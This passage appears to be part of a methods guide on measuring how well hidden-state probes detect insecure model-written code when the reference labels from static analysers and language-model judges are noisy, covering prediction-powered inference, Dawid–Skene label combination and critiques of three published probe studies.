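By our calculation, PPI was about as precise as having 3.5 times as many known colours. But the predictor had an AUROC of 0.996, far better than that of any security labeller measured so far on model-written code.

Their paper gives similar estimators for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. In its simulations, even purely random predictions made these two estimates more precise, though not the AUROC estimate. This is probably because the full set shows how often the score exceeds the cut-off, which is informative whatever the labels are. The probe's own score can also replace the cheap labels, so a researcher who has none can still gain some precision, including for AUROC.

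Medical statistics has related methods. *ssROC* (2023) combines a small gold set with many unlabelled records to evaluate algorithms that identify patients' conditions from health records, and it comes with R software. *Model-assisted semi-supervised estimation of the Mann-Whitney probability under right censoring* (2026) cites a general theory from 2025 of estimating U-statistics from labelled and unlabelled data together.

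#### A bootstrap version

A bootstrap avoids calculating the contributions and can allow for several programs from one prompt. The recipe below adapts the approach in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024), which uses an initial round of resampling to choose the weight:

1. Draw prompts or projects at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the programs from each, with their cheap labels and any gold labels.
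2. Calculate three AUROCs on the draw: the gold AUROC, the cheap AUROC on the gold programs and the cheap AUROC on all programs.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. Let *D* be the cheap AUROC on the gold programs minus the cheap AUROC on all programs. Set λ to the covariance between the gold AUROC and *D*, divided by the variance of *D*.
4. With λ fixed, make a fresh round of draws, calculate gold AUROC − λD for each one, and take the middle 95% of the results.

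For the point estimate, the researcher puts the same λ into the formula with the original data.

Resampling prompts also shows that cheap labels cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. The 28,984 programs come from only 145 tasks. If the probe's results on two programs from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the choice of tasks alone makes an accuracy of 80% uncertain by about 4.6 points either way. The interval of 2.7 points for the 95.7% labeller therefore applies only to the probe's accuracy on these 145 tasks. More programs from the same tasks would not make the estimate for new tasks much more precise.

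### Stratified and active gold sets

PPI also works with a stratified gold set. The sampling weights described earlier then apply to both the gold score and the cheap score on the gold set, but not to the cheap score on all programs. Zou and colleagues prove that this works if the selection depends only on information available before labelling and every program has a real chance of selection. The researcher also has to recalculate λ with these weights. According to Zou and colleagues, an earlier method for active selection left λ out, and its estimates can be less precise than those from the weighted gold labels alone.

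Gold labels are most useful where the probe's correctness is hardest to predict. In the running example, the best way to divide 200 labels among the four combinations of verdicts is to take 43 from each of the two groups that the analysers flagged and 57 from each of the two that they passed. This gives an interval of ±4.5 points, and taking 50 from each group gives the same interval to one decimal place. Either design is as informative as about 300 randomly chosen labels, so covering all four groups matters much more than finding the best split.

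Active selection gives each program its own probability of entering the gold set, based for example on how uncertain a language-model judge's label is. The weights can then become very large. If programs with confident labels have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, a single unexpected mistake among them represents 1,000 programs and moves the estimated accuracy by about 3.5 points. A minimum probability keeps such jumps small. Labelling only the 200 least certain programs does not work, because the other programs have no chance of selection and weighting cannot account for them.

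To compare two probes, experts need to label only the programs on which the probes disagree, since the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. Two probes that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors disagree on 32% of programs. If experts label 200 programs spread over the whole set, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±7.8 percentage points. If they instead label 200 randomly chosen disagreements, the interval narrows to ±4.4 points, but those labels can't be used to estimate how accurate either probe is.

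Cheap labels can help here too. The relevant correlation, r, is between the gold and cheap *differences*. Gao and colleagues use this correlation for machine-translation systems. For two equally good probes with errors independent of the labeller's, r² is (2g − 1)², which is about 0.07 with the analysers and 0.84 with the 95.7% labeller.

### Which estimator to use

The most important requirement is that the gold set be a random sample of the programs behind the reported score. Suppose the gold set is historical code, half of it vulnerable, and the analysers label 85% of it correctly. Suppose also that the probe is right on 80% of both the historical and the new code. Its score against the analysers' labels would be 71% on the gold set and 57.9% on the new programs. The gap arises because the analysers make more mistakes on the new code, but tuned PPI would treat the new programs as harder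 for the probe and estimate its accuracy at 73%.

Gold labels describe programs, so a researcher can reuse them for any probe that reads the same code. They don't automatically transfer to code from another language model. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. PPI++ stayed fairly stable when it used gold labels from each model. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, did worse than no correction when the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

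Estimating λ from *n* gold labels adds noise, which increases the variance by a fraction of roughly 1/*n*. With 200 labels the increase is 0.5%, but with about 25 it cancels the gain from the analysers' verdicts. Very small gold sets also make the usual intervals unreliable. Gao and colleagues developed a permutation test for such cases, though it assumes that the differences in scores are symmetric around their average.

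The cut-offs in the table are rough.

| Gold labels available | Cheap labels | Estimate to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 25, from the test set | Any | Gold labels alone, with their wide interval |
| More than 25, from the test set | r² below about 0.1 | Gold labels alone, grouped by the probe's verdict if each group has enough programs |
| More than 25, from the test set | r² above about 0.1 | Tuned PPI, grouped by both verdicts if each group has enough programs |
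| None from the test set, but error rates from similar code | J well above zero, and errors probably independent of the probe's | Error-rate correction, as a range |
| None from the test set | J near zero, or the probe trained on the same labeller's output | No corrected score until experts have labelled a sample |

A researcher who can label even 100 randomly chosen programs from the test set should usually do so before relying on error rates measured elsewhere, because the resulting estimate doesn't depend on how mistakes in the unreliable labels relate to the probe's mistakes.

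## Combining several labellers with the Dawid–Skene model

A researcher who runs CodeQL, Semgrep and a language-model judge on the same programs gets three fallible verdicts on each one. The Dawid–Skene model turns them into a single probability that the program is vulnerable. It needs no gold labels, because it estimates each labeller's error rates from the way the labellers agree and disagree. This works if their errors are independent. CodeQL and Semgrep share many errors, though, and in an example built on published figures this makes the best of three labellers look like the worst. (Figures not credited to a study are our arithmetic.)

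### The model and the EM algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. When the model is applied to code, each program has a hidden true label and each labeller has a fixed sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). The model assumes that labellers make mistakes independently of one another among programs with the same true label. Kantchelian and colleagues used a model of this kind in 2015 to combine the verdicts of antivirus products.

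Suppose the error rates and the vulnerable share *v* are known. For one program, let *a* be the chance of seeing its particular set of verdicts if it is vulnerable. This is a product with one factor per labeller, Se for a flag and 1 − Se for a pass. Let *b* be the same chance if the program is secure, with factors of 1 − Sp for a flag and Sp for a pass. The probability that the program is vulnerable is then

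T = v·a / (v·a + (1 − v)·b).

If the true labels were known instead, the error rates would be simple counts. Since neither is known, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

1. Give each program a rough starting T, such as the share of labellers that flagged it.
2. Estimate the error rates from the current values of T (the M-step). The vulnerable share is the average T. A labeller's sensitivity is the sum of T over the programs it flags, divided by the sum of T over all programs. Its specificity is the sum of 1 − T over the programs it passes, divided by the sum of 1 − T over all programs.
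3. Use these rates to recalculate T for every program (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The table shows one round on six invented programs.

| Program | CodeQL | Semgrep | Judge | Starting T | T after one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Flag | Pass | Flag | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Pass | Flag | Flag | 0.67 | 0.67 |
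| 4 | Pass | Pass | Flag | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Pass | Flag | Pass | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The starting values add up to 3, so *v* is 3/6, or 0.5. CodeQL flags programs 1 and 2, whose values add up to 1.67, so its sensitivity is 1.67 / 3, or 0.56. It passes the other four, where 1 − T adds up to 2.67, so its specificity is 2.67 / 3, or 0.89. The same calculation gives Semgrep 0.67 for both rates, and gives the judge a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.56.

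For program 2, *a* is 0.56 × 0.33 × 0.89, or 0.165, and *b* is 0.11 × 0.67 × 0.44, or 0.033. Since *v* is 0.5, T is 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.033), or 0.83. Programs 2 and 3 both have two flags, but program 2 now has a higher T because CodeQL seldom flags programs that look secure. A CodeQL flag multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by Se / (1 − Sp), which is 5, while a Semgrep flag doubles them.

Semgrep's estimated J falls from 0.33 in this round to 0.19 in the next and 0.09 in the one after, because its flags in these six programs are unrelated to the other labellers' flags. The algorithm estimates accuracy only from agreement between labellers, so Semgrep would lose weight just as quickly if it were right and the other two made the same mistakes.

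Each round of EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", raises the likelihood (the probability of the observed verdicts under the current estimates) until the algorithm converges. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that EM often stops at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The usual starting point, a majority vote, can lead to such a solution. Running EM from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood reduces this risk.

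### Majority vote and "any tool flags it"

Two simpler rules need no estimated error rates. A program counts as vulnerable under the first if most labellers flag it, and under the second if any labeller does. Firouzi and Ghafari cite an earlier study that applied the second rule to labels from manual review, CodeQL and Bandit.

We compare the rules using the CodeQL and Semgrep error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari, with 39% of programs vulnerable. We add a hypothetical judge that correctly labels 80% of the vulnerable programs and 80% of the rest, and assume for now that all three labellers make independent errors.

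| Program is called vulnerable if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any labeller flags it | 0.94 | 0.49 | 66% |
| At least two labellers flag it | 0.59 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Its Dawid–Skene probability is above 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |

The "any" rule flags nearly every vulnerable program but also half of the secure ones, and each additional tool would add more false alarms. Majority vote is more accurate overall, but the judge alone would be more accurate still, because two weak tools can outvote the judge.

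The Dawid–Skene labels match the judge's verdicts in every case. Even when both tools flag a program that the judge passes, T reaches only 0.46. The tools' verdicts still affect how certain a label is. T is 0.93 for a program that all three flag and 0.56 for one that only the judge flags, and a researcher can use this difference when scoring a probe.

### How many labellers the model needs

With *k* labellers there are 2^k possible combinations of verdicts. Their shares add up to 1, so the data provide 2^k − 1 independent proportions. The unknowns are *v* and two error rates for each labeller, or 2k + 1 in all.

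The verdicts of two labellers give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns, so many different answers fit the data perfectly. Suppose half of the programs are vulnerable, two labellers each flag half, and they agree on 68%. The model predicts exactly the same table of verdicts whether each labeller is right 80% of the time or one is right 90% of the time and the other 72.5%.

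Three labellers give seven proportions for seven unknowns. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same count for three medical tests on one population. The model can have a unique solution in this case, but because no proportions are left over, it can fit perfectly even if its assumptions are false. Four labellers give 15 proportions for 9 unknowns. The six spare proportions make it possible to test the assumptions, since errors shared between labellers will usually make the model fit badly.

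For three labellers, the solution follows from a result of Parisi and colleagues. The covariance of two labellers' flags is the share of programs that both flag, minus the product of the shares that each flags. If errors are independent,

covariance of labellers 1 and 2 = v(1 − v) × J₁ × J₂.

Writing c₁₂ for this covariance, and c₁₃ and c₂₃ for those of the other two pairs, gives

J₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / (v(1 − v) × c₂₃)).

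A labeller therefore gets a high J if its flags vary closely with those of the others. All three labellers must be informative, because if labeller 3 has a J of zero, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both zero, and the problem reduces to the two-labeller situation. Semgrep and Bandit had a J of about 0.02 on one set of SecEvalPlus programs, so adding them there would barely help.

However many labellers there are, the model fits equally well if the names of the two hidden classes are swapped. The 39% of programs classed as vulnerable would then be classed as secure, and every labeller would appear worse than chance. Parisi and colleagues choose between the two versions by assuming that most labellers beat chance. That seems reasonable for a varied group of security labellers, but on BaxBench the same two tools had a slightly negative J.

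#### Two populations instead of a third labeller

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two labellers can be enough if they label two sets of programs in which different shares are vulnerable. Each set provides three proportions, six in total. The six unknowns are the vulnerable share of each set and two error rates for each labeller.

The second set adds information only if its vulnerable share v differs from the first set's. A labeller flags a share (1 − Sp) + vJ of the programs, so its flagged share changes between the sets by J times the difference in v. If CodeQL flags 10 percentage points more programs in one set than in the other, and Semgrep flags 20 points more, Semgrep's J must be twice CodeQL's. Their covariance then gives the product of the two J values.

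*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions: disease rates differ between populations, each test has the same error rates in every population, and the tests' errors are independent given the true disease status. Constant error rates are hard to achieve with code. In A.S.E 2.0, the analysers had a J of 0.33 on generated programs and 0.70 on historical code, so combining them would give wrong estimates. Code from two language models is a more promising pair, but Fiedler found that a judge's J could differ greatly between two models' answers. The design also uses every observed proportion to estimate its parameters, so none are left to test whether the error rates are constant or the errors independent.

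### The overlap between CodeQL and Semgrep

Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewer labels allow a direct check of whether CodeQL and Semgrep make independent errors. The two tools caught the same 30% of the vulnerable programs, while independent errors would give an overlap of 18% (0.34 × 0.54, the product of their sensitivities). Semgrep therefore found 88% of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL found. Their false alarms also overlap, with both tools flagging about 6.1% of the secure programs, compared with 3.4% under independence.

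These figures come from the study's recall and precision table, which is inconsistent with the agreement rates reported elsewhere in the study. They are also rounded and cover only 108 tasks, so the exact size of the overlap is uncertain. A likely reason for the overlap is that both tools have rules for some weaknesses and lack them for others, so their errors might be closer to independent within a single CWE.

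In these data, only about a sixth of the covariance between the tools comes from their ability to tell vulnerable programs from secure ones. The rest comes from shared errors, but the model attributes all the covariance to accuracy. The next table adds the imagined judge, whose errors are independent of both tools', and assumes unlimited data. One column uses the covariance formula with the share of vulnerable programs fixed at its true value of 39%, and the other fits the full Dawid–Skene model.

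| | True value | Estimate with *v* fixed | Full Dawid–Skene estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable share | 39% | 39% | 18% |
| CodeQL's J | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Semgrep's J | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Judge's J | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Both methods reverse the order of the labellers. With *v* fixed, the estimates imply that CodeQL flags −2.5% of secure programs, an impossible value that at least warns of a problem. When the model estimates *v* as well, all the error rates lie between 0 and 1, and the model reproduces all eight verdict patterns exactly. Someone without gold labels would see a perfect fit, even though the estimated vulnerable share is 18%, less than half the true share.

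The hidden class in that solution is closer to "programs that static analysers tend to flag" than to "vulnerable programs", as the model's probabilities for individual patterns show.

| Flagged by | Share of programs | Truly vulnerable | Dawid–Skene probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 10% | 93% | 94% |
| CodeQL and Semgrep only | 5% | 44% | 82% |
| Semgrep and the judge only | 11% | 70% | 24% |
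| Judge only | 21% | 63% | 0.4% |
| None | 34% | 10% | 0.1% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels a program vulnerable only if both tools flag it. These labels are right for 69% of programs. Two simpler methods are more accurate, with a majority vote right for 74% and the judge on its own right for 80%.

Medical researchers have found biases of the same kind. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that when tests are generally positively correlated, their sensitivity and specificity look too high. However, the study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods for reading the same gene. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one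 imperfect test as the truth. In the example here, the advantage is small, with the Dawid–Skene labels right for 69% of programs and CodeQL's verdicts right for 68%.

### Language-model judges share errors too

Replacing the static analysers with more judges may not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference labels were majority votes of 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the design-effect formula turns that into

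9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies, so choosing judges from a wider range of companies would not have helped much.

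Kohli also compared Dawid–Skene with a majority vote on four datasets. On the main one, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% and the majority vote scored 72.0%. Dawid–Skene was 0.8 points better on another dataset and equal or nearly equal on the other two. The best single judge was more accurate than both methods on three datasets and about as accurate as the majority vote on the fourth. Identifying that judge requires reference labels, so this is another use for a small gold set.

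More accurate judges can share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

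Suppose three security judges are each right 80% of the time, half of the programs are vulnerable, and the judges' errors have this correlation of 0.56 within each class. The Dawid–Skene model would estimate that each judge is right about 92% of the time. The correlation on security questions may be different, since neither study measured it for vulnerability labels and Kohli warns that code review may differ from the tasks he tested.

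Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap in errors between different kinds of judge, with an average error correlation of 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effectively independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges alone did better, at 93.3%. For estimating error rates, though, a weaker labeller with unusual errors can be more useful than another strong one that repeats the same mistakes.

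### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution is to choose labellers that work in different ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why medical tests share errors. Tests may measure the same biomarker, just as two analysers may search for the same pattern. Severe disease may also be easier for all tests to detect, just as a blatant flaw may be easier for all labellers. Using a static analyser, a language-model judge and an exploit test avoids the first problem but not necessarily the second.

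A researcher can also merge similar tools into one labeller, for example by counting a flag only when both CodeQL and Semgrep raise one. This removes their overlap from the model but leaves one fewer labeller. CodeQL, Semgrep and a judge become two labellers, which is too few, so the researcher would need to add another, such as an exploit test.

#### Detecting shared errors without gold labels

With four labellers, the covariances provide a check. Suppose the labellers are CodeQL, Semgrep, a judge and an exploit test. If errors are independent, then

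c(CodeQL, Semgrep) × c(judge, exploit) = c(CodeQL, exploit) × c(Semgrep, judge),

because both sides equal v²(1 − v)² times the product of all four values of J. With the overlap in Firouzi and Ghafari's data and no other shared errors, the left side would be six times as large as the right.

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) built a method on this comparison in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*. For each pair of labellers, the method adds up the differences between the two sides over all choices of two other labellers. A large total suggests that the pair shares errors. The method then groups the labellers and assumes that each group shares a hidden intermediate verdict, which its members copy with some mistakes. Labellers in the same group can therefore make the same errors, while different groups remain independent.

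The method suits large collections of labellers. One application was a competition to find mutations in DNA, with more than 100 classifiers and over 100,000 items. With only four labellers, we cannot tell from the comparison whether CodeQL and Semgrep share errors or the judge and the exploit test do, because a large covariance in either pair raises the left side. We have to decide that from what we know about how the tools work.

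Parisi and colleagues use a related approach, which they call spectral. Under independence, the leading eigenvector of the matrix of covariances between different labellers gives their values of J up to a common factor. These values serve as voting weights or as a better starting point for EM. A group of labellers that share a different target adds a second component to the matrix, and the spectral weights are robust to such a group if it is small. But two similar analysers among three labellers are a majority, so the weights would favour them, as the Dawid–Skene model does.

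#### Adding dependence to the model

Another option is to add a term for each kind of overlap. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, the term for vulnerable programs would be 0.30 − 0.18, or 0.12, with another for secure programs. With three labellers, this makes nine unknowns for seven proportions. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that adding such terms for veterinary tests left too little information for a unique estimate, so they developed an iterative algorithm to deal with the extra unknowns.

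Four labellers give 15 proportions, more than the 11 unknowns in a model that includes both terms. The terms also need limits. CodeQL catches only 34% of vulnerable programs, so the share caught by both tools cannot exceed 34%, and the term for vulnerable programs cannot exceed 0.16. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* explains that such limits depend on the number of tests and on which ones share errors, and that simple formulas for them are rarely available for more than two tests.

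More fundamentally, the data may not show which kind of dependence is present. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, describes simulations associated with Albert and Dodd, who warned about this in 2004. Different models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and disease prevalence, but with ten or fewer tests it was typically very hard to tell statistically which of two forms of dependence was correct. The example with CodeQL, Semgrep and the judge is an extreme case. A model with 39% of programs vulnerable and shared errors predicts exactly the same verdicts as one with 18% vulnerable and independent errors, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish them.

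#### Anchoring the model with gold labels

Researchers can use gold labels to decide between them. In EM, they fix T at 1 or 0 for each program that experts have labelled and let the algorithm estimate the rest. Shen and colleagues do something similar with one judge, using a likelihood that combines data from programs that have both a gold label and the judge's label with data from programs that have only the judge's label.

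Using gold labels for a few programs won't repair a wrong model, though. If 200 programs have gold labels and 28,784 do not, the programs without them dominate the likelihood and pull the estimates back towards the solution in which 18% of programs are vulnerable. It is safer to compare that 18% with the gold set first. A random gold set of 200 programs would give a vulnerable share of about 39%, plus or minus 7 points, which rules out 18%.

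The gold set can also replace the independence assumption. Three labellers produce only eight patterns of verdicts, so the researcher can use the share of each pattern's gold programs that are vulnerable as T. The result is correct on average even if every labeller shares errors with the others. But some patterns will have few gold programs. In the example, fewer than 2% of programs are flagged by CodeQL and the judge but not by Semgrep, or about four in a random gold set of 200. Oversampling rare patterns or merging similar ones would help.

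Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking the method on about 100 trusted labels before choosing it. They tested two filters that use information about shared errors to decide which judgements to keep. None of the 11 factuality and code settings they screened met all three of their conditions: accurate enough judges, a real pattern of shared errors and a filter that beat majority vote. The overall correlation was also a poor guide to reliability. In one experiment, they changed the reference labels so that a group of judges failed together on up to 20% of the items. The correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges seemed more independent even as their majority verdicts became less accurate.

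### Scoring a probe with the combined labels

A researcher can score a probe using the values of T instead of yes-or-no labels. Program *i* then counts as Tᵢ of a vulnerable program and 1 − Tᵢ of a secure one. The researcher computes the weighted AUROC as for a stratified gold set, except that a pair in which program *i* counts as vulnerable and program *j* as secure has a weight of Tᵢ(1 − Tⱼ).

This score still shrinks towards 0.5, because a program with a T of 0.7 may be secure. Suppose the values of T are calibrated, meaning that 70% of programs with a T of 0.7 are vulnerable, and so on. Suppose also that the probe's scores are unrelated to T among programs with the same true label. A program drawn with weight T is then truly vulnerable with probability E[T²] / v, where E is the average over all programs. One drawn with weight 1 − T is truly secure with probability E[(1 − T)²] / (1 − v).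 These take the places of PPV and NPV in the AUROC law, and the attenuation factor simplifies to

Var(T) / (v(1 − v)).

The factor is 1 if every T is correctly 0 or 1, and it is 0 if every program has the same T.

If CodeQL, Semgrep and the 80% judge made independent errors, the factor would be 0.41. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a weighted AUROC of 0.62, and dividing that score's distance from 0.5 by 0.41, then adding the result to 0.5, would recover 0.80. Thresholding T at 0.5 to make labels would shrink the score less, with a factor of 0.58 and a measured AUROC of 0.67. But the weights discard less information, so the corrected weighted AUROC should be somewhat more precise.

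With the real overlap between CodeQL and Semgrep, T is badly calibrated. The probe's weighted AUROC is still about 0.62, but the formula now gives a factor of 0.67 when the true factor is 0.40. The corrected AUROC is therefore 0.68 instead of 0.80. Errors that the probe shares with any labeller would distort this estimate further.

The other approach is to enter the probe as one more labeller and use the model to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The researcher turns the probe's scores into verdicts with a cut-off, and can repeat this at several cut-offs to trace the ROC curve and estimate the area under it (AUROC). This approach needs no separate correction, but the errors of all the labellers, including the probe, must be independent of each other.

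The earlier example shows what happens if the tools break that condition. The imagined judge was right on 80% of each class, just like the 80% probe. If the probe replaced the judge, the model would therefore give it the same estimates, a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.62. The model could instead overestimate the accuracy of a probe trained on CodeQL's verdicts, because it would treat the probe's agreement with CodeQL as evidence that both are accurate.

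When a random gold set is available, T is most useful as the automatic label in prediction-powered inference. The probe's estimated score on each program is T if it calls the program vulnerable and 1 − T if it calls it secure, and the gold set corrects the average error whether or not T is calibrated. Suppose the 80% probe's errors are independent of all three labellers' errors. If the labellers' errors were also independent of each other, 200 gold labels used with T would be as informative as about 300 used alone. With the overlap between CodeQL and Semgrep, the figure would fall to about 230. Using the judge's verdicts alone in place of T would give about 270, so a researcher should check on the gold set whether the combined label is better than the best single one.

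## Rereading published probe scores and reporting new ones

The formulas for label error let a reader ask how much of a published probe score bad labels could explain. In three recent studies, the answer ranges from almost nothing to an entire headline result. All three also leave a larger doubt about what the probe detects. (Figures not credited to a study are our arithmetic.)

| Study | Code | Labels | Main results |
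| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sternfeld and colleagues | Programs that three models wrote for CWEval tasks | Functional and security tests | Mean AUROC of 0.753 for input-handling weaknesses and 0.674 for secure-defaults ones |
| Melo and colleagues | Human-written C functions | Versions before and after a security fix | Peak AUROC of 0.648; 87–88% of pairs in the right order |
| Wiryadi | Human-written Python functions | Versions before and after a security fix | AUROC of 0.77–0.85 on SVEN; 61–67% of pairs in the right order for unseen weaknesses |

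Only Sternfeld's team used model-written code.

### A gap between types of weakness

Sternfeld and colleagues made small changes to prompts and checked whether the resulting programs still worked and were still secure. In one Python task, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to drop the check that kept an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. They changed each token in 18 ways, producing roughly 2,000 programs per task. For each combination of model, language and task, they trained a separate probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt and tested it on a fifth of the programs. They excluded combinations where fewer than 10% of the changes altered the outcome.

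The probes did better where a program has to check or clean untrusted input (0.753) than where it has to choose a safe setting, such as a strong algorithm (0.674). Sternfeld's team suggest that a model commits to a program's structure before it starts writing but picks individual settings along the way. Worse labels in the second group could also produce the gap. If the first group's labels were perfect and the probes were equally good on both groups, an attenuation factor of 0.69 (0.174 / 0.253) in the second group would explain the whole gap.

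If the tests' only mistake were to pass insecure programs, 31% of the programs that passed would have to be insecure for label error to account for the whole gap. In A.S.E 2.0, new variants of the exploits broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original attack. At that rate, the factor would be 0.93 and a true score of 0.753 would be measured as 0.735, a drop that accounts for less than a quarter of the gap.

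The labels may even be worse in the first group. A test can measure the length of an encryption key directly, but it can detect an injection only by trying an input that gets past the program's checks. Label error would then make the gap look smaller than it is. To decide between these possibilities, a researcher needs the tests' error rates for each CWE, measured on a gold set that covers both groups.

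The AUROC law may not hold here anyway, because every program in a combination is a solution to the same task. A test that misses an insecure design misses it every time. If a typo in the prompt decides which of two insecure designs the model writes, and the test catches only one, a probe that predicts the design will get a high AUROC even though both are vulnerable.

The target, "functional and secure", is a bigger problem than label error because it puts broken programs in the same class as insecure ones. On the unchanged prompts, 85% of CodeLlama's C programs didn't work and 5% worked but were insecure, so broken programs made up 94% of that class. For Qwen3-Coder's Python programs, the share was 27%. Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether a program would work, and found a similar average score and the same pattern across CWEs. The gap may therefore reflect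 which programs the models can get working as much as which they can make secure.

They also sorted the CWEs into two groups by hand, and two CWEs fit their groups poorly. Weak AES encryption scored 0.761 in the low group, and XPath injection scored 0.640 in the high one. Their p-value of 0.009 for the gap between the groups would overstate the evidence if the AUROCs influenced the grouping.

### A low AUROC beside a high pair score

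Melo and colleagues studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of C code, the main one with 1,618 pairs of vulnerable and secure functions. They used a logistic probe to classify functions individually. For pairs, they subtracted the average hidden state of the secure functions from that of the vulnerable ones to get a direction, then counted how often the vulnerable version in a held-out pair lay further along that direction than the secure version.

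The pair result limits how much bad labels can have lowered the AUROC. If the direction matches the labels on half of the empty pairs (those with no real difference in security), at most 26% of the pairs are empty. Each empty pair has exactly one wrong label, so the attenuation factor is at least 0.74, and correcting for it raises the AUROC from 0.648 to at most 0.5 + 0.148 / 0.74 = 0.70. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens instead of using the last one changed the AUROC by 0.117, more than twice the largest possible correction.

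The two results could also both be correct without any label errors. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.648 then means that the class averages are 0.54 standard deviations apart. That difference is small compared with how much scores vary among unrelated functions for other reasons. But the two versions of one function share most of their code, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If those scores have a correlation of 0.89, the same difference puts 87% of pairs in the right order.

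#### A direction that tracks patches

The 26% limit doesn't hold if the direction tracks changes that security commits usually make, such as adding error handling, because it would then win most of the empty pairs too. If it wins every genuine pair and a fraction *e* of the empty ones, empty pairs make up 0.13 / (1 − e) of all pairs.

| Empty pairs won | Most pairs that could be empty | Highest corrected AUROC |
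| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 26% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 33% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 43% | 0.76 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.92 |

If the direction won 87% of the empty pairs, the pair score would set no limit. The labels could be very poor, or the true AUROC could be no better than the measured one, and we could not tell which from the pair score. The last column is an upper limit because the measured 0.648 would include some credit for recognising patches.

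Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may capture code changes in general. A direction learned from buffer overflows ordered 83.9% of information-disclosure pairs correctly, but a direction that tracked patches would carry over in the same way. They also checked for an effect of length, since the vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average. With length removed, the AUROC still peaked at 0.64–0.66. Their table of length-controlled results includes the AUROC but not the pair score, on which the 26% limit depends.

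Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They trained linear probes on six open models and tested them on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, with no project in both the training and test data. The probes ordered 81–82% of the pairs correctly. On pairs matched for length, they ordered 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only word frequencies. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probe's signal "follows code that a patch adds".

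An added bounds check may be what makes a function secure, so a probe that detects it may be working as intended. But the same probe might respond to any added code. A researcher can test this on pairs of older and newer versions from commits that did not affect security. A vulnerability probe should score the older version higher in about half of these pairs. With 100 pairs, the result is accurate to about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 87%. Such pairs may be hard to find. Melo and colleagues say that such data are scarce for C, and they cite a C++ refactoring dataset with only 16 examples.

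Cichoń and Dmitruk's full dataset has 5,705 pairs, and someone has reproduced the vulnerability in 1,541 of them by running the code. Using only those 1,541 should remove nearly all the empty pairs, but a direction that tracks patches would still do well on the pairs that remain.

### Weaknesses the probe has not seen

Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five open models on SVEN Python functions covering four types of weakness. On 152 SVEN functions from other projects, the AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.846. He then tested the probes on PatchEval, a set of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and their fixes. On 147 pairs with weaknesses outside the four training types, the probes ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61–67% of cases.

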